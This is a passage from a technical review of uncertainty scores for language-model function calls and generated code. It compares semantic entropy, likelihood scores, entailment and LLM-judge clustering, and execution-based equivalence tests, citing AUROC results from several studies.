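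On the combined tasks, the likelihood score had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for semantic entropy with syntax trees and 0.72 with exact matching. It beat the syntax-tree version on every set of requests that Ye and colleagues tried. On answerable requests, the lead was too small and too uneven across models to be statistically significant. The lead was larger where some requests had no answer. On the simple tasks with irrelevance requests added, the likelihood score reached 0.81 against 0.75 and did better with all eight models.

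This is the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues found for one-sentence answers, where clustering by meaning clearly beat a score based on probabilities alone. It also limits how much any clustering test can help with function calls. Replacing exact matching with syntax trees gained 0.02, and dropping clusters gained another 0.02 while using one output instead of ten.

Some other scores based on a single output work less well. On the combined tasks, averaging the log-probabilities instead of adding them gave an AUROC of 0.71, and using only the least likely token gave 0.72. The average did nearly as well as the sum on each task separately, so combining the tasks seems to hurt it. A request that needs several calls gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and averaging removes that information. Even output length alone had an AUROC of 0.61 on the combined tasks.

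Like exact matching, the likelihood score has the weakness of responding to differences in form. If a model splits its probability evenly between single and double quotation marks, the score rises by 0.69, although the call is the same either way. Ye and colleagues therefore tried a version that counts only the tokens where a different choice could make the call wrong. These are mainly function and argument names, values, and the punctuation that determines whether another argument or call follows.

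This change raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78, but the gain was not consistent across models. It did make the score more useful as a probability. The calibration error, which is the gap between a method's stated probabilities and the actual rate of correct answers, fell from 0.147 to 0.091.

For models that do not provide token probabilities, syntax-tree matching with discrete semantic entropy was the best option in the study.

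### Does heavier sampling close the gap?

Drawing ten samples at temperature 1 may not work best for outputs that vary so little. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. If two alternatives have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, raising the temperature to 1.5 changes them to about 0.88 and 0.12. The chance that all ten samples agree then drops from 60% to 27%.

Ye and colleagues varied the temperature and the number of samples one at a time. The table shows results for semantic entropy with syntax trees on the combined tasks. Each value is the baseline of 0.74 plus the reported change.

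| Temperature, with 10 samples | AUROC | Number of samples, at temperature 1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 0.74 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 20 | 0.76 |
| 2.0 | 0.74 | 30 | 0.77 |
| 3.0 | 0.73 | 40 | 0.77 |

At a temperature of 1.5, clustering overtakes the plain likelihood score and matches the version restricted to meaningful tokens. Above 1.5, the added randomness hurts more than it helps. More samples also help, up to about 30, whereas on the trivia questions of Kuhn and colleagues, using more than ten made no significant difference. The improvement on function calls is consistent with the explanation that ten samples often miss the few alternatives a function call has.

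These figures show clustering at its best, because they use the temperature that turned out best on the same requests. A user who picked 1.5 in advance for another model might gain less. Neither change closed the gap on the sets with irrelevance requests, where clustering stayed 0.02 to 0.07 behind the likelihood scores.

### Which score is better for refusing calls?

Ye and colleagues used two measures besides AUROC, which depends on the whole ranking. A system that refuses its least certain calls depends mainly on how the most uncertain calls are ranked.

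- The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) compares a score with a perfect one that rejects wrong calls first. A PRR of 0.4 at 30% means that, over rejection rates from 0 to 30%, the score achieves 40% of the possible reduction in errors.
- The normalised area under the risk-coverage curve (NAURC) averages the error rate over every possible number of accepted calls. It is 0 for a perfect score and 1 for a random one, so lower is better.

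| Score on the combined tasks | AUROC | PRR at 30% | PRR at 50% | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, exact matching | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy, syntax trees | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Sequence likelihood, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

For a system that refuses up to 30% of its calls, syntax-tree clustering worked slightly better than the plain likelihood score on all eight sets of answerable requests, although the likelihood score had the higher AUROC on all of them. The likelihood score does equally well when it is restricted to meaningful tokens. Syntax trees also have a clearer advantage over exact matching in this setting, with a PRR of 0.43 against 0.38. Ye and colleagues did not test these differences for significance.

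Clustering does much worse on NAURC, probably because of ties. Whenever all ten samples for a call fall into one cluster, the entropy is exactly 0, so entropy can't be used to rank those calls by safety, while the likelihood score still can. The ties matter when a system acts only on its very safest calls, but not when it refuses only its most doubtful ones.

### What about agents that make many calls?

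Each request in the Ye study took a single turn and came with every function definition. An agent chooses each call after reading the result of the last, so its errors can build up. Ye and colleagues expect the likelihood score to keep its advantage with agents, because they attribute that advantage to the rigid format of function calls and not to the benchmark.

Later work gives this some support. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, scored individual steps in multi-step banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. They compared calls by function name and by arguments sorted by name, which ignores argument order, as syntax-tree matching does. On runs without an attack, a score based on average token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80 across three models, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for a score based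 on the majority-vote share.

That comparison somewhat disadvantages the vote share because Bhandari and Lingthep used only four outputs per step, one at temperature 0 and three at 0.7, so the share could take only four values. Ye and colleagues found that fewer samples and lower temperatures both weaken clustering.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence can be well calibrated at every step of a task and still be wrong for the whole run, because the errors at different steps are related. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is about 60% if the errors are independent, but 95% if they always occur together.

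Comparing whole runs raises a different problem, because two runs can contain the same steps in a different order. Abichandani and colleagues describe one run that books a hotel and then a flight, and another that books the flight first. Their method compares the runs step by step, so it records two contradictions even though both runs end with the same bookings. Exact matching and syntax-tree matching would also treat both steps as different. This is a mistake only if the order doesn't matter for the task.

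Another option is to ignore the calls and cluster the final answers. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Last Step Matters* for agents that research difficult questions on the web. Discrete semantic entropy over eight complete runs had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.84, while the confidence the agent stated at the end of a single run had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.92. Clustering did better on one of the three question sets, and stated confidence did better on the other two. But a score that needs eight finished runs comes too late to stop a harmful call. Scores available during a run predicted the final result poorly, and halfway through, none had an average AUROC above 0.60.

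Simple entropy scores based on probabilities can also fail over long runs. In *From Sequence to Structure* (2026), an entropy baseline had an AUROC of 0.57 on customer-service conversations, 0.51 on command-line tasks and 0.60 on general research problems. These figures measure how well the baseline predicts whether the whole task succeeds, so they don't contradict the better results for single calls.

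The strongest current models also remain untested on this question. Ye and colleagues left them out because token probabilities are unavailable for most of them and the largest open ones were too big for the team's hardware. Larger models may well write calls with even less variation, which would leave fewer differently written but equivalent calls for clustering to group.

Models that reason at length before acting could shift the comparison the other way. Once the model has chosen a function and its arguments in its reasoning, the tokens of the call may be nearly certain, even if another attempt would have led to a different call. A likelihood score computed on the call alone would miss that uncertainty, but repeated samples that include the reasoning could reveal it.

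## Why do entailment models fail on program code?

Standard entailment models do badly on program code because they tend to put every program written for a problem into one cluster, even when the programs behave differently. Comparing outputs by meaning should still help more on programs than on function calls, because programs can vary much more. Two programs can do the same job with different variable names, loops and order of steps, and have hardly a line in common.

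The main evidence comes from *Functional Entropy*, which tested uncertainty scores on 1,711 programming problems.

| Language | Problems | Kind of task | Solved, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,055 | Competition problems | 51–91% |
| Java | 386 | Basic tasks, such as processing strings and lists | 48–57% |
| SQL | 270 | Database queries | 21–45% |

Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5) each wrote eleven programs per problem. One was written at temperature 0 and graded, and the other ten were written at temperature 1. A Python or Java program counted as correct if it passed all the tests, and an SQL query if its output matched a reference query's output. The researchers then clustered each model's eleven programs for a problem with a DeBERTa-large entailment model trained on MNLI, as Kuhn and colleagues had done for short answers.

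For more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, all eleven programs landed in a single cluster. Java was slightly better, occasionally producing two or three clusters. Semantic entropy computed from these clusters had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53 on Python for four of the models and 0.74 for the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 0.48 to 0.56 on Java and 0.47 to 0.58 on SQL, so it ranked programs little better than chance. The same entropy formula reached 0.83 to 0.86 on the same Python programs when a language model judged which ones were equivalent, so the formula did not cause the low scores. All five models are now old, but using newer models to write the programs would probably not prevent the collapse, because it happens in the entailment model.

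Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, had already seen semantic entropy fail on code. They had GPT-3.5 write five Python programs for each problem and measured the correlation between the entropy and the share of tests that the top program passed. On the easy problems, the correlation was −0.04 with DeBERTa's clusters, indistinguishable from no relationship, and −0.56 when they clustered the programs by analysing what each one does. They do not report how many clusters DeBERTa formed, so their result confirms that its clusters were uninformative but not that it merged too many programs.

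### Why does a single cluster make the score useless?

When every program is in one cluster, the entropy is 0 whether the programs are all correct, all wrong in the same way, or all wrong in different ways. GPT-4o-mini solved only 21% of the SQL problems, but more than 80% of the problems produced a single cluster. So for at least 59% of the problems, the query was wrong and the entropy was 0, the score for complete certainty.

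AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so a score that is nearly always 0 stays close to 0.5. Suppose that a share *a* of the problems with wrong programs produce more than one cluster, and a share *b* of those with correct programs do. Ignoring the difference between two clusters and three,

AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) / 2

If *a* and *b* are both 20%, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. If a model solves half the problems and 20% of problems are split, the highest possible AUROC is 0.70, which requires every split to fall on a wrong program.

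The same formula shows how Gemini 2.5 Pro could be an exception. It got only about 95 of the 1,055 Python problems wrong, so a few dozen splits among those problems can raise the AUROC substantially. If half of those 95 problems had more than one cluster, and 2% of the others did, the AUROC would be 0.74. Only about 66 problems would need to be split, so the clustering could still have collapsed on nearly all the rest. *Functional Entropy* does not itself explain the exception.

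### How can one character change a program?

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that counts the people in a list who are younger than a given age. It writes eleven programs that differ only in the line that does the counting.

| Line that does the counting | Programs | By behaviour | Exact matching | Entailment, if it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return sum(age < limit for age in ages)` | 4 | A | A | A |
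| `return sum(a < limit for a in ages)` | 3 | A | B | A |
| `return len([x for x in ages if x < limit])` | 2 | A | C | A |
| `return sum(age <= limit for age in ages)` | 2 | B | D | A |
| **Discrete semantic entropy** | | **0.47** | **1.34** | **0** |

The first and last lines differ by one character. With a limit of 18 and people aged 17, 18 and 30, the first returns 1 and the last returns 2, because `<=` also counts the person who is exactly 18. They return the same number whenever nobody's age equals the limit. The first and third lines look much less alike, but they always return the same number. A test that judges equivalence by resemblance would get both pairs wrong.

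Sharma and David give a real example of this kind. The task was to count the passengers over 60 from a list of 15-character strings, one per passenger, with a phone number at the start and the age near the end. GPT-3.5 wrote three correct, equivalent programs. Two loop over the list directly but name the loop variable differently, and the third loops over its indices. An older model, CodeGen, wrote three wrong programs that read the age from the phone number. They differ only in the positions they read, such as `[0:3]` in one and `[5:7]` in another, so each counts something different.

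The three wrong programs resemble each other more than the three correct ones do. A judge that relied on resemblance would be more likely to merge the wrong programs, and so would rate the wrong answer as more certain. Exact matching can't separate the two cases either, because it puts each set of three programs into three clusters, with an entropy of 1.10. The correct entropy for GPT-3.5's programs is 0.

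### What causes the collapse?

*Functional Entropy* measured the collapse, but the causes are still inferred. No study has changed one possible cause while keeping the others fixed.

One possible cause is the training data. DeBERTa learned entailment from the English sentences in MNLI, which would not teach a model that the difference between `<` and `<=` matters. Networks can learn such things from code. *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (2023) tested models trained on code in a restricted setting and found that their internal representations placed equivalent programs closer together than programs that looked more alike but behaved differently. The models also predicted the right operators after the researchers renamed variables and moved conditions around. But the paper did not test entailment, and its models differed from DeBERTa in more than their training data.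 A direct test would train one entailment model on sentences and an otherwise identical one on labelled pairs of programs.

A deeper problem is that entailment relates statements that can be true or false, while a program is a set of instructions, which are neither. The same problem arises with a function call such as `transfer(amount=100)`, which is a command. Ye and colleagues attribute the poor result of entailment clustering on function calls to this kind of mismatch.

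The definition of entailment can apply to programs if we read each program as a claim about what it returns for every input. Two programs that always finish and use no randomness then either make the same claim or contradict each other on at least one input. Mutual entailment is then the same as functional equivalence, and one-way entailment is impossible. But MNLI has no examples that use this reading, and an entailment model trained on it must output one of three labels even if none applies. This explains why the model's labels on code are unreliable, but not why it outputs "entailment" so often, when "neutral" would seem the natural label for two texts that assert nothing.

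Textual overlap could explain why DeBERTa wrongly merges programs that behave differently. Programs written for the same problem usually share a function name, arguments and most keywords, and may differ in only one important token. If DeBERTa treats near-identical texts as entailing each other, it will merge such programs. This fits the Python and SQL results, but *Functional Entropy* did not check whether pairs with more overlap were more likely to be merged. The Java results are harder to explain this way. Java programs contain a lot of fixed boilerplate, such as class declarations and type annotations, so they should overlap most, yet the collapse was slightly milder there. The Java tasks were also simpler and their solutions probably shorter, so a difference may have taken up more of the text.

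The last possible explanation is input length. Sharma and David's programs averaged about 200 tokens, so a pair has about 400 even without the two copies of the problem, far more than a typical sentence pair in MNLI.

Software can make this worse by cutting long inputs. *Functional Entropy* released its methods in a library called UQLM. According to CVS Health's *uqlm.nli.nli.NLI*, the documentation for the library's entailment comparison, it cuts each response to 2,000 characters by default to avoid running out of memory. Two long programs that differ only after that point would look identical to the model. But length is unlikely to be the main cause, because a program of 200 tokens normally fits within the limit, and the method also failed on basic Java tasks and on function calls, which are shorter still.

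### Does the entailment model notice any difference at all?

Some information about correctness survives in the model's probabilities. *Functional Entropy* also tested a graded score, the non-contradiction probability, which needs no clusters. As CVS Health's *Non-Contradiction Probability* describes it, the program takes the entailment model's probability of contradiction between the original output and each sample, in both directions, and averages these values:

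NC = 1 − average of ½ [p(y contradicts s) + p(s contradicts y)], over all samples s

Here y is the original program. Suppose the entailment model labels every pair "entailment" on two different problems, but the average probability of contradiction is 0.02 on the first and 0.20 on the second. Clustering gives both problems an entropy of 0. The graded score is 0.98 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so it can still be used to rank the first as more certain.

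The table compares the AUROC of this score with that of semantic entropy. The last row is for CodeBLEU, which measures how similar two programs are by comparing their token sequences, their syntax trees and how values pass between variables. CodeBLEU does not support SQL.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, entailment clusters | 0.50–0.53; 0.74 for one model | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
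| Non-contradiction probability | 0.70–0.71 | 0.66 or less | 0.67–0.79 |
| CodeBLEU similarity | 0.74–0.81 | 0.66–0.69 | – |

On Python and SQL, the graded score did much better than the clusters from the same entailment model, so part of the clusters' weaker performance comes from forcing each comparison into a yes or a no. It is hard to tell how much, because the two methods also differ in other ways. The graded score uses the probability of contradiction and compares every sample with the original program, while greedy clustering uses the label "entailment" and compares each sample with the representatives of clusters.

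The graded score may also be measuring how similar two programs look rather than whether they contradict each other. This would happen if DeBERTa gave a slightly higher probability of contradiction to programs that look less alike. CodeBLEU measures similarity directly, and it did better on Python. SQL may be different. The researchers suggest that queries such as `SELECT height, weight FROM mytable` are close enough to English for DeBERTa to capture part of their meaning, but they warn that 270 problems are too few for firm conclusions about SQL.

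A stricter threshold, such as requiring a 99% probability of entailment before grouping two programs, might recover some of the lost information while still producing clusters. Hoche and colleagues found that a stricter threshold helped their encoder on prose, but *Functional Entropy* does not report such a test on code.

### Why are the errors on code the reverse of those on prose?

On prose, the most damaging errors of entailment models were wrong splits, such as separating a full sentence from a bare name that gave the same answer. On code, their main error is wrongly merging programs that behave differently. These errors could both result from relying heavily on how similar two texts look. Prose answers can state the same fact at very different lengths, so equivalent answers may look different, while programs for the same problem tend to follow the same outline, so they may look alike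 even when they behave differently.

If this is right, entailment models should also split equivalent programs that look different, and some evidence suggests they do. In *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025) used a larger DeBERTa model to cluster Python programs for the 164 problems in HumanEval. On some problems, the model separated similar programs because they used different variable names or kinds of loop. The researchers looked for an entailment model trained on code but found none.

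Foodeei and colleagues don't count these wrong splits, but judging by their averages, splitting seems not to have been the general pattern. With ordinary sampling, ten programs per problem had an average semantic entropy of 0.55, far below the maximum of 2.30, even though 77% of the programs failed. Wrong programs often fail in different ways, so a good test might well have found more disagreement. But the team sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which makes outputs more alike, and some of the entropy may be low because programs really did make the same mistake.

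Ye and colleagues report only the AUROC for function calls, which doesn't show whether DeBERTa wrongly merges calls or wrongly splits them. It could plausibly merge two transfers that differ in one digit of the amount, or separate two calls that list the same arguments in a different order. The remedy depends on which error is more common, because a stricter threshold reduces wrong merges but adds wrong splits.

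### Would exact matching do better on code?

Exact matching can't confuse `<` with `<=`, but equivalent programs rarely have the same text. None of the code studies discussed here reports an AUROC for exact matching, so we can only infer how badly it would do.

Sampled programs of ordinary length rarely match exactly. Suppose every token in the model's most likely program has a probability of 0.97, the average that Ye and colleagues found for function calls. If that program is 200 tokens long, its probability is about 0.002. Ten samples will then all differ at least about 90% of the time, so almost every problem gets the maximum entropy, as with long prose.

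The ranking is then as uninformative as when every program falls into one cluster. However, a system that runs only programs with low entropy would run nearly nothing with exact matching, whereas it would run nearly everything if all the programs were in one cluster.

Exact matching would work better on shorter or more predictable code. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the most likely 200-token program has a probability of 0.13, so identical samples would turn up fairly often, and their number might give some indication of the model's confidence. Identical samples could be similarly common for short SQL queries.

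On longer programs, exact matching loses the pattern that makes sampling useful. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) starts from the idea that correct solutions cluster together. The same correct algorithm can be written in many ways, and the probabilities of all these versions add up within one class of equivalent programs.

The nearest published tests compare text more loosely than exact matching does. Sharma and David tried a method that groups programs by shared tokens, then measures how much the model's next answer depends on its previous one. The resulting score had a correlation of −0.02 with the share of tests passed on GPT-3.5's easy problems. The correlation reached only −0.22 with clusters based on behaviour, so the scoring rule accounts for some of the weakness. Grouping by shared tokens could also wrongly merge programs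 that exact matching would keep separate.

Similarity in form can help predict whether a program is correct, as CodeBLEU's AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 on Python shows. CodeBLEU gives partial credit, so two programs that differ in one variable name still count as similar. Exact matching counts them as different, just as it would two unrelated programs.

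## Which other tests of equivalence work for code and queries?

Tests designed for code approximate functional equivalence by comparing what programs do instead of how they look. The simplest is to ask a general-purpose language model whether two programs behave alike. The others look for an input on which the programs behave differently. They run both programs on shared inputs, have a model write inputs likely to expose a difference, or use symbolic execution, which analyses the code mathematically.

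### Why can no test be perfect?

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every valid input. The input to a database query is the content of the database, so two queries are equivalent if they return the same result from every valid database.

No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P finishes. We would write one program that runs P, ignores its result and returns 0, and another that returns 0 immediately. These two are equivalent exactly when P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

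*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* describes deciding whether two programs are equivalent as coNP-hard, even for programs that always finish. One input that gives different outputs is enough to prove that two programs differ, but proving that they never differ can mean ruling out every possible input, and no known method does that quickly in all cases.

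A test that searches for a difference between programs is conclusive only when it finds one. If it finds none, the programs are put in one cluster, so its typical error is to merge programs that aren't equivalent. A language model that judges equivalence by reading the code can make that error and can also separate equivalent programs.

### Two ways to remove duplicates

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the rest in their original order. Six of ten samples use `return list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, which works because a Python dictionary keeps its keys in insertion order. The other four use `return sorted(set(items))`, which puts the items in ascending order.

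| Input | Order-keeping program | Sorting program |
|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 2, 3]` | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[1, 2, 3]` |
| `[3, 1, 3]` | `[3, 1]` | `[1, 3]` |
| `[1, "a", 1]` | `[1, "a"]` | Error |

The correct discrete semantic entropy is 0.67, but a test that merges the two versions gives 0. Exact matching and syntax-tree matching both give 0.67, but only because every copy of each version has the same text. If the list were named `values` instead of `items` in some samples, both tests would put equivalent programs in separate clusters.

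### Can a language model judge whether programs behave alike?

*Functional Entropy* replaced the entailment model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labeled each pair of programs "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent". The greedy clustering procedure was unchanged, but each pair needed only one call because equivalence is symmetric. The researchers computed three scores from these labels. The table gives the range of AUROCs across five models and the best score that needs only one output. That score is based on the token where the model was least certain, as measured by the entropy of the most likely alternatives.

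| Language | Share equivalent to the temperature-0 program | Entropy | Number of clusters | Least certain token, no clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.83–0.87 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Java | 0.62–0.69 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.62–0.70 | 0.63–0.67 |
| SQL | 0.66–0.78 | 0.67–0.84 | 0.68–0.84 | 0.62–0.71 |

A score from a single output did at least as well as clustering on function calls, but clustering was clearly better on Python programs, which can be written in many more ways.

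Clustering helped little on Java. The judge may have made more mistakes there, or the models may have repeated the same errors in every sample. The study did not check the judge on Java, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

For Python and SQL, the researchers ran the programs to check the judge's clusters. They called a cluster of two or more programs pure if all its members gave the same results on the tests. To measure wrong splits, they grouped programs that gave the same results, found the largest set in each group that the judge had put in one cluster, and counted the programs left over.

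| Programs checked | Pure clusters | Programs wrongly split off |
|---|---|---|
| Python, by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 10.3% |
| Python, by GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% | 17.9% |
| SQL, by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | At most 45.1% |
| SQL, by GPT-4o-mini | 93.1% | At most 42.4% |

The Python result for GPT-4o-mini is the most convincing evidence that the judge rarely makes wrong merges. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python problems, so even a judge that merged everything would often have formed pure clusters. For SQL, the check recorded only whether each query was right or wrong, so a cluster of queries that are wrong in different ways counts as pure. GPT-4o-mini got 79% of the SQL problems wrong.

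The split rates could be too high, because programs that agree on a finite set of tests may still differ on other inputs. This matters most for SQL, where the check treated all correct queries as equivalent. If the judge does put two of ten equivalent programs in a second cluster, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.50. *Functional Entropy* concludes that such splits do not reduce AUROC, because AUROC remained high. But the SQL figures are for correct queries, and splitting those makes correct answers look uncertain, so a more accurate judge might well raise AUROC further.

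Replacing the judge with a smaller Gemini model changed the AUROCs by at most 0.02, while GPT-4o-mini lowered them by up to 0.07. The researchers also shuffled the samples ten times on sets of 100 problems, which typically changed the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04. Order may explain only part of this change. The share of samples equivalent to the temperature-0 program does not depend on order, but it still varied by 0.05 to 0.06 between runs on SQL because the judge sometimes labeled the same pair differently.

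The judge's instructions also affect what counts as equivalent. With the Python and Java prompt, the judge decides whether two programs would generally produce the same results, allowing for "minor variations in edge case handling". A careful judge should separate the two ways of removing duplicates, since they give different results on most unsorted lists. But the prompt omits the original task, so the judge can't determine whether order matters. It might treat the difference as minor, or separate the programs even when the user would accept any order.

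The SQL prompt is stricter, because two queries are non-equivalent if their results differ on even one valid database. But its instructions on row order conflict. Suppose one query is `SELECT DISTINCT city FROM customers` and the other adds `ORDER BY city`. The judge is told to ignore row order unless both queries specify it, but also to consider it if either query does. A clearer prompt might remove some of the wrong splits.

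### Running the programs on shared inputs

Execution-based clustering runs every program on the same inputs, lists each program's outputs, and groups programs whose lists are identical. The inputs need no expected answers because the method compares the programs only with each other.

Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared this method with four others in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, using LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. They sampled 12 programs per problem and had a language model write the test inputs. Entropy from execution-based clusters correlated most strongly with correctness for each of four representative models. The correlation was weaker for clusters from CodeBLEU, and generally much weaker for those from an entailment model, code embeddings and symbolic execution. The comparison did not include a language model as judge.

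Wei and colleagues also tested how well the entropy could decide which programs to accept. The table shows the share of correct programs a system would accept if its threshold let through 10% of the incorrect ones.

| Model | Entailment clusters | Execution clusters | Execution clusters, samples from two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 62% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 9% | 36% | 77% |
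| gpt-oss-20B | 12% | 81% | 87% |

Accepting programs at random would also give 10%, so the entailment clusters were almost useless. Mixing samples from two models helped because different models often make different mistakes. In an experiment on easy problems where at least three of six programs were wrong, five or six of Qwen3-8B's programs fell into one incorrect cluster 49% of the time. Taking three programs each from Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B reduced this to 6%. The system returns a program from the largest cluster, so part of the gain in the table may come from the second model changing which program is returned.

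### Why do finite tests cause only wrong merges?

Equivalent deterministic programs give the same output on every valid input, so running them on valid test inputs never separates them. Programs that differ can still be grouped together if none of the chosen inputs exposes the difference, so any error from this test makes the entropy too low.

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors* gives the probability of such a wrong merge. If two programs differ on a share δ of inputs, and someone draws m test inputs at random, the chance that all of them miss the difference is

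P(wrong merge) = (1 − δ)^m

| Share of inputs that expose the difference | Chance of missing it with 10 tests | With 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | Almost 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

In the duplicates example, a few random tests are usually enough to tell the two programs apart. If a list contains three different values in random order, their first appearances are in ascending order one time in six. The two programs therefore differ on five sixths of such lists, and three tests miss the difference only about 0.5% of the time. But people often write example lists in ascending order, such as `[1, 2, 2, 3]`, and a model that generates test inputs may do the same. Even a hundred such tests would miss the difference, and the formula doesn't apply to them because it assumes random inputs.

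The paper used this approach to decide when to return a program. It drew 50 programs each from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, had GPT-4o generate the inputs, and returned a program only if the largest cluster met a size threshold. On LiveCodeBench, this cut the error rate among returned programs from about 65% to 2%. With a stricter threshold, none of the returned programs were wrong, but only 15.6% of the problems were answered. The remaining errors at the looser threshold came from misreading the problem, a mistake that many samples can share.

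When a task has only one correct output for each input, two programs with different outputs can't both be correct. The chance that two random samples disagree is therefore at most twice the chance that a random sample is wrong. In the duplicates example, two samples disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so at least 24% of the samples must be wrong, and 40% actually are.

In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) use this kind of disagreement to detect errors. Their detector identified about two thirds of incorrect programs, with no false alarms on the average task.

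### When does execution split equivalent programs?

A nondeterministic program can cause wrong splits. A third way to remove duplicates, `list(set(items))`, can return strings in a different order each time Python starts, so two identical copies of this program could end up in separate clusters. A time limit can also cause wrong splits if a slow program only sometimes finishes in time.

Execution can also separate programs that are equally correct. If the user had asked for the distinct items in any order, `[3, 1]` and `[1, 3]` would both be right. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, encountered this problem on BigCodeBench, whose tasks can involve several files, random operations and many valid outputs, so they grouped programs by the conditions in the specification that each program satisfied. For the duplicates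 task, such conditions might be that no item appears twice and none is missing. Their AUROC on BigCodeBench was 0.67, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for the same score on LiveCodeBench.

Inputs outside the intended range cause unnecessary splits too. The list `[1, "a", 1]` makes the sorting program fail, but this matters only if the function has to handle lists that mix numbers and text. Methods also differ in how they compare failures. He and colleagues put programs in the same cluster only if they fail with the same type of error, while other methods treat all errors alike.

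### Is a judge as good as running the code?

Published results disagree sharply. The table shows AUROCs for programs that GPT-4o-mini wrote for LiveCodeBench.

| Study | Test | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Functional Entropy* | Language-model judge | Entropy | 0.86 |
| He and colleagues | Language-model judge | Entropy | 0.61 |
| He and colleagues | Execution | Whether the samples differ from the top program | 0.53 |
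| He and colleagues | Execution | How much the samples differ from the top program | 0.84 |

The last score, new in the study by He and colleagues, measures the distance between two programs by the share of test inputs on which their outputs differ, with smaller penalties when both programs fail. It averages the distance from the top-ranked program over all samples. If the top-ranked program keeps the order and the sorting programs differ from it on nine of ten inputs, the score is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If they differ on only one input, the score is 0.04. Entropy is 0.67 in both cases.

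The two results for a language-model judge differ by 0.25, although the model, the benchmark and the type of score are the same. The judge or its instructions are a more likely cause than the sampling temperature. He and colleagues sampled at 0.6 instead of 1.0, which makes the programs less varied, but the same programs gave an AUROC of 0.84 with the new score, so they varied enough to predict errors.

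The 0.53 is also surprising. He et al. attribute their improvement over it to measuring how much programs differ. But the share of samples equivalent to the temperature-0 program, a score used in *Functional Entropy*, doesn't measure this either, and it had an AUROC of 0.86. Each team got the best results with its own method, and the weak baselines may partly reflect how each team set them up. The results suggest that a well-instructed judge and execution can each reach an AUROC of about 0.85 on these problems. To tell which is better, a study would have to cluster the same programs with both methods and apply the same score to the clusters.

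### Writing inputs that look for a difference

A fixed set of inputs can miss a difference that is obvious to anyone who reads the code. Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, introduced a method called ProbeGen that uses the code to choose the inputs:

1. A language model reads two programs and writes inputs on which they might differ.
2. The system runs both programs on these inputs.
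3. If the outputs match, the model sees them and tries again.
4. If the outputs differ, a language model judges whether the difference matters for the task.

In the duplicates example, one program uses `sorted`, so the model might try a list that is out of order, such as `[3, 1, 3]`. It might also try `[1, "a", 1]`, and the filter in step 4 would have to check whether the task allows such a list. The filter's input includes the task description, so it can also dismiss a difference in order when order is irrelevant.

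Allamanis and Yin first used ProbeGen to check ordinary unit tests. They had various models write about 10,000 solutions to a set of Python problems, encouraging varied and sometimes faulty programs. ProbeGen found an important difference from the reference solution in 24.3% of the solutions that passed every unit test. When two of the researchers checked a sample of these differences, they agreed with the filter 77.1% of the time, which reduces the estimate to about 18.7%. Even tests that people write carefully can therefore group together many programs that behave differently.

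Without the filter, ProbeGen would have rejected another 18.8% of the solutions that passed, mostly over unimportant differences. ProbeGen also missed real differences, which the unit tests exposed in 12.5% of the cases where it had found none.

ProbeGen starts with every program in one cluster. It picks a random pair from the largest cluster, searches for an input that separates the two, and runs that input on all the programs. It then splits any cluster whose members differ in a way that matters, and repeats this up to ten times. Two programs stay together until an input separates them, so a small search budget produces wrong merges.

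Choosing a program from the largest cluster raised the share of correct answers from 40.6% to 44.6%. Without the filter, the share remained at 40.6%, which shows that unimportant differences can cancel the benefit of a more thorough search. Random inputs from a standard testing tool gave no improvement either. Allamanis and Yin did not compute an uncertainty score from the clusters, so these results don't show whether ProbeGen would give a higher AUROC than shared inputs.

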